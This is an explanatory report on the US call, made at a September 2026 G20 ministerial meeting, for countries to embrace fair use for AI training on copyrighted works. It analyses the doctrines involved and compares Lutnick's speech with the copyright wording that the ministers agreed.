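# The US call for G20 countries to allow AI training on copyrighted works, September 2026

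## The Chapel Hill meeting and the copyright rules at issue

In a speech about artificial intelligence in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked G20 ministers to embrace "fair use", the American doctrine that excuses some copying of protected works without the owner's permission. *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators work*, a Reuters story carried by CTV News, described his request as a call to let AI companies train their models on creators' work while finding a way to "protect artists". The ministers' joint statement, released that afternoon, did not adopt the request. It mentions consent alongside copyright exceptions and leaves the question to each member's own legal processes.

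### The G20 and its ministers' meetings

The G20 started in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as an informal forum for finance ministers and central bank governors. It became a forum for presidents and prime ministers after the crash of 2008, according to *The G20* by the South African Institute of International Affairs. It has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The presidency rotates every year. Smaller meetings develop proposals over the year, and the leaders take them up at a summit, according to the Belfer Center's *The G20 Explained* (2025). The United States took over the presidency from South Africa in December 2025 and holds its summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the United Kingdom has the next presidency.

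The Chapel Hill meeting was one of the smaller ones, an "Innovation Ministerial" for commerce and technology ministers. Lutnick hosted it for the Commerce Department and Michael Kratsios for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which he directs. It took place at the Carolina Inn on 1 and 2 September, according to an advisory from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

China sent its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) names the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, as Japan's representative. Russia also attended. The AFP story *G20 finance leaders close talks marked by US welcoming Russia* (2026), published in New Vision, reports that the participants posed for two group photographs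 so that the Europeans could keep apart from the Russian delegation.

South Africa, a founding member, was absent because the United States had not invited it. President Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in 2025 and then excluded the country from the G20 during the US presidency of the group, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). Its absence probably explains why Lutnick, quoted in IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), says that "all 20 countries" agreed. Without South Africa, the G20 has 20 members, if the European Union and the African Union are counted as countries.

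Technology executives had a large part in the programme. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of SpaceX spoke by video on the first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Alex Karp of Palantir and Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part on the second. Authors, publishers and other creators have sued Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic over the use of their work in AI.

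Copyright was a small item on a broad agenda. The statement has six "pillars", which cover topics including innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce skills, standards and supply chains. Pillar 4 covers intellectual property. The ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles, a US-proposed set of guidelines on emerging technologies. As the statement describes them, the principles cover research, commercialisation and adoption, but not copyright.

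How the G20 works determines what such a statement can do. A review published by the South African Presidency (2025) describes the G20 as an informal group, with no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat, that decides by consensus. Any member can therefore block a sentence it dislikes.

In the same week, the G20 finance ministers, meeting in Asheville, failed to agree on a common declaration. China rejected four of the 17 paragraphs, and the hosts issued a chair's statement instead (Kirton, 2026, *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*). The foreign ministers also ended their meeting without a joint text, according to China Daily's *G20 FM meeting ends without joint communique amid deep divisions* (2026). Agreement at Chapel Hill was therefore an achievement for the hosts. It also means that the copyright passage had to be acceptable to every government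 in the room, including those whose laws differ sharply from America's.

The text that the G20 (2026) issued is not legally binding, so no member has to change a statute because of it. The ministers mostly "recognize", "encourage" and "aim to" in it, and its opening paragraph calls on members to develop their own policies and preserve their sovereignty over emerging technologies.

The wording can still matter. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) argues that governments cite G20 language as a reference point when they act at home, and that other countries would negotiate against the American position at Chapel Hill until December. This is a commentator's judgement, offered without worked examples. It is plausible for a sentence that clearly leans one way, but less so for one that leaves the question to each country, which gives ministers much less to cite.

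The leaders meeting in Miami can repeat the ministers' language, sharpen it or leave it out. The group will differ slightly from the usual one because the US list omits South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright gives the rightsholder (the author, or the publisher, label, studio or news company that owns the copyright) control over certain acts, the oldest of which is making copies. It does not restrict reading, which a person can do without making a copy, but a computer must make at least one copy of a book to process it, and an AI developer usually makes several.

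Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over large amounts of data. For a language model, the developer first gathers and stores text, then filters it and removes duplicates. Software breaks the remaining text into short fragments. The model predicts each fragment from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more likely, repeating this across the whole collection. The trained model is a very large set of numbers and contains no library of files. However, it can reproduce some passages almost word for word, often because they occurred many times in the data. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and the state's Senate Judiciary Committee cited this occasional reproduction as one reason the legal status of training is in dispute.

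Public debate often treats three separate acts as one. First, a developer obtains copies of works, which may involve buying and scanning books, licensing an archive, collecting pages from the open web or downloading from a pirate site. Second, the developer trains a model on those copies. Third, the finished model generates output for users, which may resemble a protected work.

Each act can be lawful or unlawful regardless of the other two. A company that paid for every book in its collection could still infringe if its model reproduces chapters on request, and one that downloaded pirated files could be liable for doing so even if its model never reproduces a line. The question of whether AI training is legal often covers all three acts, and a rule about training itself may leave the law on obtaining works and on model output unchanged.

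### Fair use

Fair use is a defence. A US court that faces unauthorised copying can excuse it after weighing four factors, which Congress wrote into the copyright statute:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or meaning, and whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the work. Novels and songs get stronger protection than mainly factual writing.
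3. The amount taken, judged against what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that book authors brought in California, shows how the factors apply and why the separate acts matter. In 2025 Judge William Alsup considered two uses of the authors' books: Anthropic's permanent digital library, and the training of its Claude models on part of that library. He then divided the library into books that Anthropic had bought and scanned and books that it had downloaded from pirate collections. An analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, explains his reasoning on each factor.

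| Factor | Training the model | Library copies, bought and scanned | Library copies, pirated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |

Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training. He likened it to teaching a child to read, accepted that a good model needs many whole books, and saw no sign that Claude's answers were replacing the authors' works in the market. He did not excuse the pirated library, even if Anthropic planned to put the files to a fair use later. He did not have to rule on infringing outputs because the authors had not alleged any.

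The decision is a limited guide because it comes from one trial court and Anthropic agreed to settle before the case reached trial. In a report released in May 2025, the US Copyright Office reasoned largely as Alsup did on the first three factors but differed on the fourth. Alsup held that authors have no protected right to a market in training licences, so losing that market does not count as harm, while the Office thought it does. If lost licence fees count, the fourth factor can weigh against a developer even when its model does not compete with any book. The Office also declined to predict results in general. The law firm Finnegan summarises the report as saying that fair use is decided case by case and that no one can prejudge the outcome.

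A country that "embraces fair use" would therefore adopt a method for assessing individual uses, and its judges would decide over years of litigation when AI training is lawful. They might not rule the way American technology companies hope.

### The other legal tools

Lutnick mentioned fair dealing along with fair use. Unlike fair use, fair dealing, the rule in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and India, excuses copying only for purposes listed in the statute, such as research, private study, criticism or news reporting. A court first asks whether the copying was for a listed purpose, and only then whether it was fair. Commercial AI training does not clearly fit any of the usual purposes, so a developer must either bring it under one of them, most likely research, or persuade parliament to add to the list.

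A text and data mining (TDM) exception permits copying works for computer analysis through a specific statute rather than a general doctrine. Depending on its wording, it may cover AI training. CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026), a paper from a technology industry association, lists Japan, Singapore, Israel and the European Union among the places with such an exception or a similar legal basis. These laws differ in how much control they give rightsholders. The EU's rule for commercial mining, for example, lets developers use a work unless the rightsholder has opted out. Under laws with no opt-out, a rightsholder's objection alone does not prohibit the use.

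Under prior consent, a developer may use a work only if the rightsholder has agreed beforehand, which in practice means a licence and usually a fee. This differs from an opt-out mainly when the rightsholder does nothing, either because they have never heard of the rule or because no one can trace them. Their work is then available for training under an opt-out but not under prior consent. A training collection may hold millions of such works, so the default determines whether developers can use most of the material.

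A statutory licence lets anyone use copyrighted works for a set fee, without the rightsholder's permission. In the United States, for example, once a song has been released on record, another artist may record a cover version without asking the songwriter, as long as they pay the official rate. A statutory licence for AI training would spare developers from negotiating with each owner and guarantee creators some income. But creators could not refuse to have their work used, and someone in government would have to decide what a work is worth as training material.

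### The three-step test

International treaties limit the copyright exceptions a country can adopt. Since its 1967 revision, the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has allowed exceptions to the right of reproduction only on three conditions. The 1994 TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum intellectual property standards for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), extends nearly the same conditions to exclusive rights generally. Every G20 country belongs to the WTO.

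An exception must meet all three conditions. It must be confined to "certain special cases", must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work (the ways rightsholders ordinarily earn money from it), and must not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders' legitimate interests. Some harm is allowed under the third condition as long as it is not unreasonable, and lawyers often argue that paying the rightsholder can reduce the harm from an otherwise doubtful exception to a reasonable level.

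A WTO panel applied the test to the United States in 2000. American law let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music to their customers without paying the songwriters. The panel ruled against this exemption because it covered a substantial majority of the country's eating and drinking places and close to half of its shops, too many to be a "special case". The panel upheld a narrower exemption for small, home-style equipment. The United States paid compensation for a time but left the law unchanged, which suggests that the test is hard to enforce against a large economy.

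For AI training, the second condition is the most contested. If selling training licences is now a normal way to earn money from an archive, a free exception for commercial developers cuts directly into that income. Defenders of broad exceptions answer that a model extracts patterns from works and does not deliver their expression to an audience, so the exception does not affect the ordinary market. The copyright scholar Sag relies on that idea in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* when he calls training a "nonexpressive" activity. This dispute over a treaty is close to the one between Alsup and the Copyright Office over a domestic statute. The first condition is also a problem, because an exception that covers every kind of work and every kind of commercial model is hard to describe as a special case. An opt-out or a statutory fee makes an exception easier to defend under the test. A government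 that wanted to make training as free as possible would have to take the test into account, whatever the G20 ministers had agreed.

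## What the United States asked for

Lutnick made his appeal on the second day of the meeting, in a speech that also covered standards, manufacturing and investment. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the text. The fullest transcript, which has cuts, is in *Lutnick urges G20 countries to allow AI training for innovation*, a post on a copyright scholar's blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World. *US Commerce Secy Lutnick urges AI-IP balance at G20* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, covers some of what the transcript omits.

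### The speech

Lutnick said the United States had proposed "statements" to the group that expressed ideals all the members shared. He said intellectual property rights protect innovation, including in AI. Protecting those rights and promoting AI were "not competing goals", he said, although doing both was "the tricky part". He wanted a system that supports creators and inventors and still leaves AI companies room to compete and sell their products. He said the balance mattered because private investment would drive technological progress.

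On copyright, he said that existing laws provided "important foundations" but that AI would raise complex questions in every jurisdiction. He said governments therefore had to "establish doctrines and make sure we embrace fair use, fair dealing", which he called tools for balancing the interests of creators and innovators. He added that how these doctrines applied to AI would depend on "the facts and circumstances that you each address in your own economies".

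The transcript breaks off here. According to IANS, Lutnick also spoke about trade secrets and asked countries to protect each other's intellectual property and provide effective remedies for violations. "You have to protect your own," he said, but also "others coming into your market". He said countries that did only one would have less opportunity.

For copyright, this demand adds little to existing law. The Berne Convention and TRIPS already require members to give foreign authors the same protection as their own, a rule known as national treatment. The rule doesn't prevent AI training, since a country that lets developers train on its own novelists' books can let them train on American novels too. The demand matters more for patents and trade secrets. AI companies have a large stake in trade secret protection because they keep much of what they know about building models secret.

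Lutnick closed by asking for "frameworks that protect creators and inventors" without creating barriers for the next generation of innovators. He told the ministers, "You'll never be able to stop it," and said they should therefore embrace it.

### How the press read it

Reuters (Rozen and Whittington) reported that Lutnick wanted governments to permit training on creative works but also to "protect artists". The part about training is a paraphrase, and Lutnick never mentions training in the published parts of the transcript. He does say "protect artists", but in a sentence about what copyright does. He may have been more direct in a passage that the blog cut, but that seems unlikely, because the blog's author was selecting the parts about fair use and had good reason to keep such a line.

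The same Reuters story, however, opens by saying that the United States urged countries to "develop rules" on how AI companies use copyrighted material, which is a much weaker request than asking them to allow training. The stronger version spread more widely. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick had argued for letting companies train on protected works, and presented this as an appeal for less regulatory scrutiny.

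IANS erred in the other direction by leaving out Lutnick's call for governments to embrace doctrines such as fair use. It reported that he called on them to determine how those doctrines would apply to AI, which is close to what he said afterward.

Lutnick's words support a reading between these two. He explicitly recommended exceptions to copyright. In the published passages he did not mention consent, licences or payment, which are the other ways of balancing the same interests. His audience also knew that his government considers training lawful, and the Justice Department told a court so the same day. Reuters was therefore right about the direction he was urging. But he did not ask any country to declare training lawful, and he said the answer would vary from place to place.

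Some of the vagueness comes from the wording. "Facts and circumstances" may simply describe fair use, which American courts decide case by case, or it may be a concession that each government can reach its own answer. The pairing of fair use with fair dealing is also odd if the aim was to allow AI training. The United Kingdom or Canada could reply that it embraced fair dealing long ago, and commercial training would be no more clearly lawful there than before. Lutnick also didn't say which "barriers" he meant, which could include a duty to ask authors for consent or a safety rule. Rozen and Whittington noted that he offered no specifics on how to protect creators without creating barriers, and the transcript confirms this.

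The U.S. Department of Commerce's summary of the meeting, *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026), does not highlight the appeal. In it, Lutnick praises the ministers' text for ensuring that intellectual property frameworks "foster and protect innovation", but does not mention copyright or fair use.

### What embracing fair use would mean abroad

The United States can embrace fair use without changing its law. A country whose law contains only a list of exceptions would have to change something, and Lutnick did not say what. Such a country has three main options.

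A parliament could enact an open-ended defence like American fair use. The four fair use factors are easy to copy into a statute, but their meaning comes from decades of American rulings on parodies, search engines and scanned books. Courts elsewhere would start without rulings of their own and could follow the American ones or ignore them. Settling what the law allowed would take years of litigation, which would be a problem for a government that had changed its law to attract developers.

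EU member states could not take this step alone. Alexander Bibi, a Frankfurt lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Training AI on copyrighted content is not infringing, says Trump administration*, explains that EU law limits member states to an exhaustive list of copyright exceptions. France, Germany and Italy would first need the EU to change that list.

An open-ended defence also leaves much to private lawsuits. Bibi's London colleague Gill Dennis points out that only organisations with significant resources can sue a developer, and only if they know that it used their material. She was referring to the United States, where authors can at least join class actions and claim fixed sums per work without proving their losses. In a country without these options, an author with a good case that a developer's use was not fair might never sue.

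With a text and data mining (TDM) exception, the legislature sets out in advance when developers may train on copyrighted works, so developers and rightsholders learn the rules sooner. It can also attach conditions, such as the EU's opt-out, which in Bibi's view keeps AI training there under rightsholders' control. A government could therefore adopt an exception, tell Washington that it had acted, and still let newspapers refuse to have their articles used for training.

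Courts could interpret an existing exception more broadly, for instance by treating commercial training as "research" under fair dealing. This needs no new statute, but someone has to sue, and a government cannot dictate the result. Courts also have less room to do this where the law lists both the permitted purposes and the people who may rely on them.

Lutnick's call to "establish doctrines" points towards new legislation, while his remark about how doctrines "apply" fits the courts better.

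Whichever route a country took, the effect on American companies might be modest. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where the copying happens generally governs it. Bibi notes that if training takes place outside the EU, European law can regulate only the model's output. A French fair use doctrine would therefore do little for a model trained in Texas. It would help companies that train in France, including French competitors. Washington would probably gain indirectly, because broad exceptions abroad would make it easier for American firms to train there and would leave fewer strict laws for other governments to copy.

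### The wider message on AI rules

The copyright appeal was part of a broader campaign against new AI regulation. Before the meeting, Rozen (2026) reported, citing prepared remarks, that Kratsios would ask countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". A White House official told her that the United States would also press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI development.

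Kratsios made that case on the first day. He credited American progress in AI to "flexible policy frameworks", and officials and executives contrasted the country's lighter approach with the EU's (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). After the ministers had agreed, he gave drone delivery as an example of a technology that did need new rules, because existing aviation rules were not designed for its large-scale use (IANS).

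His test is harder to apply to copyright than to drones. Copyright law already covers the copying of books by computers, so a government that wants to use existing rules first has no obvious reason to write either a new consent requirement or a new exception for AI. In countries whose laws list specific exceptions, the American advice to avoid new AI rules is hard to reconcile with its advice to embrace fair use. Nobody at the meeting is reported to have mentioned this, which may be because an exception removes a restriction.

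Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged the ministers to regulate real-world problems rather than "theoretical harms". According to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*, he compared AI to water, roads and electricity, and said the worst outcome for a country is to be "left behind". He also said that Nvidia would invest nearly $1 trillion in American infrastructure this year, partly because of the country's regulatory environment. His distinction between theoretical and real harms does not settle the copyright dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether a lost licence fee is a real harm.

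The other executives wanted different things. Rozen and Whittington reported that Musk accused the EU of a policy that "inhibits progress", while Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on open-weight models, whose core elements anyone can download. Hassabis asked governments to set up safety tests for AI systems. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told ministers by video that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI and that he opposed a new regulator, according to Curi. None of these reported remarks concerned copyright, and Lutnick seems to have been the only prominent speaker to raise it.

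The day before the speech, Lutnick told a reporter that making American technology successful around the world was an important part of his job (Axios, *Lutnick's G20 summit flex*, 2026). Asked whether the administration would regulate AI more heavily, he answered, "No, the opposite." He also said that China's open-weight models could never take the lead because they "study off" American ones. In his closing remarks, he told countries that they would succeed if they rolled out the red carpet, and that trying to stop AI would slow them down (IANS, *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick urges AI push to ease trade barriers*, 2026).

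The administration was less settled on AI policy at home. In June it had imposed temporary controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, which Lutnick called a one-off. Curi reported that the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were competing for influence over AI policy, and that officials were still debating whether to create a regulatory body for AI, even though they were asking other countries not to create one. A White House spokesperson called the report of a rift "fake news".

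### US policy at home

The administration had set out its domestic position on copyright on 20 March 2026, in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page set of recommendations to Congress. In it, the administration says it believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but acknowledges "arguments to the contrary" and wants the courts to decide. It asks Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision.

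The White House also asks Congress to consider letting rightsholders bargain with AI companies as a group. Under American antitrust law, publishers who agree on a common price risk a lawsuit for price-fixing. An exemption would let them negotiate together, much as music rights societies license songs for many writers. But the administration says any such law should not specify "when or whether such licensing is required".

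That condition weakens the offer. If the courts hold that training is fair use, a developer can leave the negotiations and train anyway, however many publishers are on the other side. Rightsholders would still have things to sell, such as access to paywalled archives, but their position would be far stronger if the courts ruled against the developers. *Trump's copyright deal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), whose writer has argued that training is highly transformative, maintains that backing both fair use and licensing is consistent. It cites Google, which won fair use cases over its search engine and its scanned books and later paid news publishers to feature their work. The example shows that a company may pay when the law does not force it to, but not that authors in general can expect payment.

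In July 2025, Trump had said more bluntly that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article a model learns from, and that they had to be able to use that "pool of knowledge" without "the complexity of contract negotiations" (TheWrap, *Trump Says It Is ‘Not Do-able’ for AI Companies to Pay*). Collective licensing is the usual answer to that problem because it replaces thousands of contracts with one. The March recommendations leave room for it, but Trump did not mention it in his speech and, judging by the published transcript, Lutnick did not offer it to the G20.

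A second difference between the US advice at home and abroad is the role of the legislature. At home, the administration's approach is to state its view of the law, leave the decision to judges and keep Congress out of it. This works because US judges can already apply fair use. In a country whose copyright law instead lists specific exceptions, a government that wants fair use has to ask parliament for it.

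The March document is a proposal and changes no law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the White House hoped to advance legislation with Congress within a few months. Even Republicans might not agree on the copyright part. Two days before the document was released, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill, the "Trump America AI Act", that differed notably from the White House's position on copyright, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy.

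US courts had also yet to settle how fair use, the doctrine Lutnick was recommending, applies to AI training. It was still in dispute in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI on 20 November 2026, eleven weeks after his speech. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counted 55 outside parties that had filed briefs, besides her own organisation, the Authors Alliance.

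### The unpublished American draft

Lutnick said the United States had "proposed statements", which means that an American draft existed. The administration does not appear to have made it public. When Kratsios told reporters on 1 September that China had signed the Carolina Principles, he did not give them a copy of that document either, Rozen and Whittington reported.

Lutnick's speech gives some indirect evidence of what the draft said about copyright. Several of his sentences closely match the text that the G20 ministers released that afternoon, including the phrase about balancing "the interests of creators and innovators". But he named fair use and fair dealing, while the ministers wrote of consent and of exceptions in general. The most likely explanation is that the American draft named the two doctrines and other members had them removed. Lutnick's staff may instead have started from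 the finished text and added the American terms for the speech. He referred to "our statements" and thanked the group for its work, so negotiators may have settled the wording before he spoke, in which case he was asking ministers to embrace a doctrine that their statement did not name.

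## What the ministers agreed on copyright

The ministers addressed copyright in Pillar 4 of their consensus statement, which covers intellectual property (IP) and AI. The pillar has four paragraphs and about 350 words, and only one paragraph is mainly about copyright. The wording is mild even for a diplomatic text. In eight of the eleven sentences the ministers "recognize" something, in another they "acknowledge" something, and in another they encourage members to help build capacity. The word "should" appears only once, in a sentence saying that IP law should "closely accompany the role of AI in innovation", a vague phrase that could be read in many ways.

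The ministers did not use the terms "fair use" or "fair dealing" in the G20 statement, and they did not tell members to allow AI training. They used the word "training" only for teaching people skills.

### The text of Pillar 4

In the first paragraph, the ministers recognise that IP law can help inventors, creators and other rightsholders and still leave "opportunities for AI development and deployment". They say this helps to sustain investment in AI and the production of creative works and inventions "by humans". That phrase is a small concession to creators, because it treats human work as worth sustaining in its own right. The ministers then stress the importance of studying how "existing IP frameworks" apply to AI. A government that wants to wait could cite that sentence, but it is less useful to one that wants a new exception or a new duty to license.

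The second paragraph is mostly about patents and help for developing countries. The ministers call AI a tool that can enhance "human ingenuity" and "our fundamental understanding of the inventive process". Lutnick had used similar words in his speech, according to the transcript on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, but he said that AI raised "new questions about our traditional view" of that process, a point the ministers left out.

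The third paragraph, on copyright, begins with the "essential role" of copyright protections in safeguarding the works of "authors, artists, innovators, and other rightsholders", with no qualification about AI. The ministers then acknowledge that copyright and AI present "complex legal and policy questions across jurisdictions". This is hard to reconcile with either the American administration's belief that training is lawful or the view that unlicensed training is obviously infringement.

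The ministers compromised by leaving each member to decide how copyright law applies to AI. They mention national and international legal rules, giving "prior and express consent" and copyright's "limitations and exceptions" as examples, and say these have played a "critical role" in striking a balance between creators and innovators in "some members' jurisdictions". How these apply to AI, they say, "remains appropriately resolved through each member's established legal processes".

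"Limitations and exceptions" is the usual treaty term for rules that allow people to use a work without the rightsholder's permission. It covers American fair use, a narrow right to quote a book in a review, a text and data mining exception with an opt-out, and a statutory licence. Lutnick can therefore truthfully say that the ministers acknowledged fair use, and a government with a short, closed list of exceptions can truthfully say that they acknowledged its list.

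"Prior and express consent" means that a developer must get an author's explicit agreement before copying a work. The EU's rule for commercial mining would not meet this standard, because it allows copying when an author has simply not objected. The EU rule belongs instead among the exceptions mentioned in the same sentence.

The ministers' wording also raises the status of exceptions by presenting them and consent as equal tools for striking a balance. In most copyright statutes, consent is the general rule, and the legislature has to spell out any exception. An American negotiator could fairly count the wording as a gain, even though it mentions consent.

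The limit to "some members' jurisdictions" is odd if taken literally, because every G20 country requires consent for many uses of a work and has exceptions. The most likely explanation is that the wording let each government accept the half of the sentence it disliked as a description of other countries' law. The wording also means that neither consent nor exceptions counts as a common G20 standard. The ministers say that both "have played" this role, but they don't claim that either will work for AI.

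"Established legal processes" could mean courts or parliaments. If it means courts, it matches the White House's domestic position, which is to let judges decide. But passing a statute is also an established process, so a parliament could require consent for AI training, or create a broad exception, and still be acting within the text. The phrase gives less support to a new international agreement on the subject, since the ministers left the decision to each member.

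The fourth paragraph covers trade secrets and enforcement. The ministers recognise the importance of "ensuring fair and appropriate remuneration" and of remedies against misappropriation, "in accordance with applicable legal frameworks". They don't say who should pay whom, or for what. The sentence is about IP in general, so the remuneration could be for inventors or patent owners as easily as for novelists. Where a court finds that training is fair use, the applicable legal framework requires no payment, so a developer who pays nothing has not gone against the statement.

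### Lutnick's requests and the ministers' text

Lutnick's speech and Pillar 4 share enough wording to compare them directly. His requests in the table come from the published transcript, except for the last two. The one on foreign companies comes from IANS's report of the speech, and the one on training is Rozen and Whittington's paraphrase.

| What Lutnick asked for | What the ministers wrote | Outcome |
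|---|---|---|
| Recognition that IP rights foster innovation, including in AI | IP frameworks have a "significant role" in "incentivizing innovation" | Adopted |
| Room for AI "competition and commercialization" | "Opportunities for AI development and deployment", along with creative works "by humans" | Softened |
| Recognition that copyright and AI raise complex questions | "Complex legal and policy questions across jurisdictions" | Adopted |
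| An embrace of "fair use, fair dealing" | "Limitations and exceptions", next to "prior and express consent" | Balanced by an opposing phrase |
| Application according to each economy's "facts and circumstances" | "Each member's established legal processes" | Adopted |
| No barriers for the next generation of innovators | No matching sentence in Pillar 4 | Absent |
| Protection and effective remedies for foreign companies' IP | Enforcement and remedies under "applicable legal frameworks", with no mention of foreign owners | Softened |
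| Permission for AI companies to train on creators' work | No matching sentence | Absent |

The ministers adopted the US requests that required no country to change its laws, agreeing that the copyright question is complex and that each country will answer it in its own way. Many members would have had to pass new laws to embrace fair use, and on that point the ministers added an opposing phrase.

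Pillar 6, on supply chains, is loosely related to the "barriers" that Lutnick wanted countries to avoid. In it, the ministers seek to address "unnecessary market access barriers", such as slow permitting and rules that keep data inside a country. They do not list a duty to ask authors for consent, and it would be hard to justify reading the phrase to include one.

### Where the consent wording came from

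No published account identifies the government that proposed "prior and express consent" or "fair and appropriate remuneration". IANS quoted Lutnick as saying that consensus took "an enormous amount of work", but he did not say which passages needed it.

The wording suggests that it came from Brazil. Article 29 of the Brazilian copyright statute, Law 9.610 of 1998, requires the author's "autorização prévia e expressa" (prior and express authorisation) for the use of a work. The article's list of uses includes reproduction, inclusion in a database and storage on a computer, all of which happen when a developer assembles a training collection. Brazil also held the G20 presidency in 2024, when culture ministers adopted the group's most detailed wording on copyright and AI.

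The EU is a less likely source, at least for the word "express". In *Soulier and Doke*, a 2016 case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, the EU's Court of Justice held that an author must consent before a work is used, but that the consent may be implicit. A European drafter working from that case would have had no reason to add "express". The remuneration phrase is closer to European law, since the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives authors and performers a right to "appropriate and proportionate remuneration" when they license their rights.

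The claim that Brazil proposed the consent wording is still an inference. Lawyers writing in Spanish use the same pair of adjectives, so the wording could have come from Argentina or Mexico, and several delegations may have worked on the sentence. The United States accepted it, although its administration believes that developers need no consent to train on copyrighted works.

### Earlier G20 wording

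The G20 had dealt with copyright and AI before Chapel Hill, mostly through its culture ministers. In November 2024 the G20 culture ministers (2024) met in Salvador da Bahia under Brazil's presidency and emphasised "appropriate payment for rights holders in the digital environment". They encouraged members to consider safeguards, which "could include transparency over AI model inputs and outputs". They said they would promote AI whose training datasets represent many languages and cultures, "in full respect of copyright and other intellectual property rights". They also wanted more international discussion of AI's effects on rights holders, especially at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

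In their passages on AI, the culture ministers mentioned neither consent nor exceptions. Their phrase "in full respect of copyright" doesn't by itself mean that training needs a licence, because a developer who relies on a valid exception is fully respecting copyright law. But the ministers wrote about training, payment and transparency together, and their text leaned towards rightsholders overall.

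Ten days later in Rio de Janeiro, the G20 leaders (2024) kept only part of this. They called for "strengthened and effective global engagement" on copyright in the digital environment and on AI's impact on copyright holders. They supported "fair pay" for people who work in culture but did not mention payment for rightsholders as such. Their paragraph on culture also does not mention transparency about what goes into AI models. The copyright scholars Rocha de Souza and Schirru describe the leaders' text as "less assertive" than the culture ministers' declaration.

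The closest match in 2024 to the Chapel Hill meeting was the meeting of G20 digital economy ministers in Maceió that September. Their declaration does not mention copyright (G20 digital ministers, 2024). It mentions IP mainly alongside privacy and human rights, in lists of laws that AI and data policy should be consistent with.

South Africa's presidency in 2025 brought consent into the discussion. A chair's statement from the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025) ties access to datasets in indigenous and local languages to respect for copyright and to "fair remuneration". In an annex about a workshop, the chair described data governance as "key to consent and compensation for rights holders". A chair can issue such a statement without every member's agreement, so it shows what the South African hosts wanted on record but doesn't establish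 that the United States or any other member accepted it.

Culture ministers met again that October and produced the *KwaDukuza Declaration* (2025). Arendse, the chief executive of Business and Arts South Africa, reads it and that year's leaders' declaration as commitments to fair remuneration and stronger protection for artists. She works for the arts sector in the host country, so she had reason to read them generously. When South Africa's culture minister, Gayton McKenzie, handed over to the United States, he asked it "to champion digital fairness for creators everywhere", according to the Antiquities Coalition, a group that campaigns against the looting of cultural heritage.

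Pillar 4 omits much of the earlier language. The Chapel Hill ministers did not mention WIPO, transparency over training data, or respect for copyright in training. The 2024 texts called for global engagement, but the 2026 text leaves the question to each member. The ministers kept a reference to payment but made it vaguer and placed it outside the copyright paragraph. "Fair and appropriate remuneration" appears to combine the "appropriate payment" of 2024 with the "fair remuneration" of 2025. Reusing familiar wording in this way would be normal for diplomats.

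The ministers also added references to consent and exceptions. Consent had appeared in the 2025 chair's statement but not in the wording on AI and copyright that the culture ministers and leaders agreed in 2024. None of those passages had mentioned exceptions. The mention of exceptions helps the American side, because until then the G20's detailed wording on copyright and AI had been almost entirely about protecting rightsholders.

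### The Carolina Principles

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) received more press attention than Pillar 4. In it, the ministers list 24 aims, none of which mentions copyright. IP comes up once, in an item that encourages members to share the results of discontinued research projects while respecting the law on privacy, security, data protection and IP rights.

The part on technology adoption contains the item that might affect copyright. The ministers aim to reserve new regulation for "novel considerations" that current law cannot deal with properly. They add that new rules should fill gaps "rather than duplicating existing protections". An AI company could cite this against a new law requiring consent for training, but the same reasoning is also an argument against a new copyright exception, as it is with Kratsios's similar test.

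"Regulation" here is also unlikely to include copyright. The ministers write about regulators, permits, supervised tests and performance standards, which are used to regulate things like drones and medical devices. Copyright is a property right that owners enforce mainly by suing, and in most countries no regulator decides whether a particular copy is lawful.

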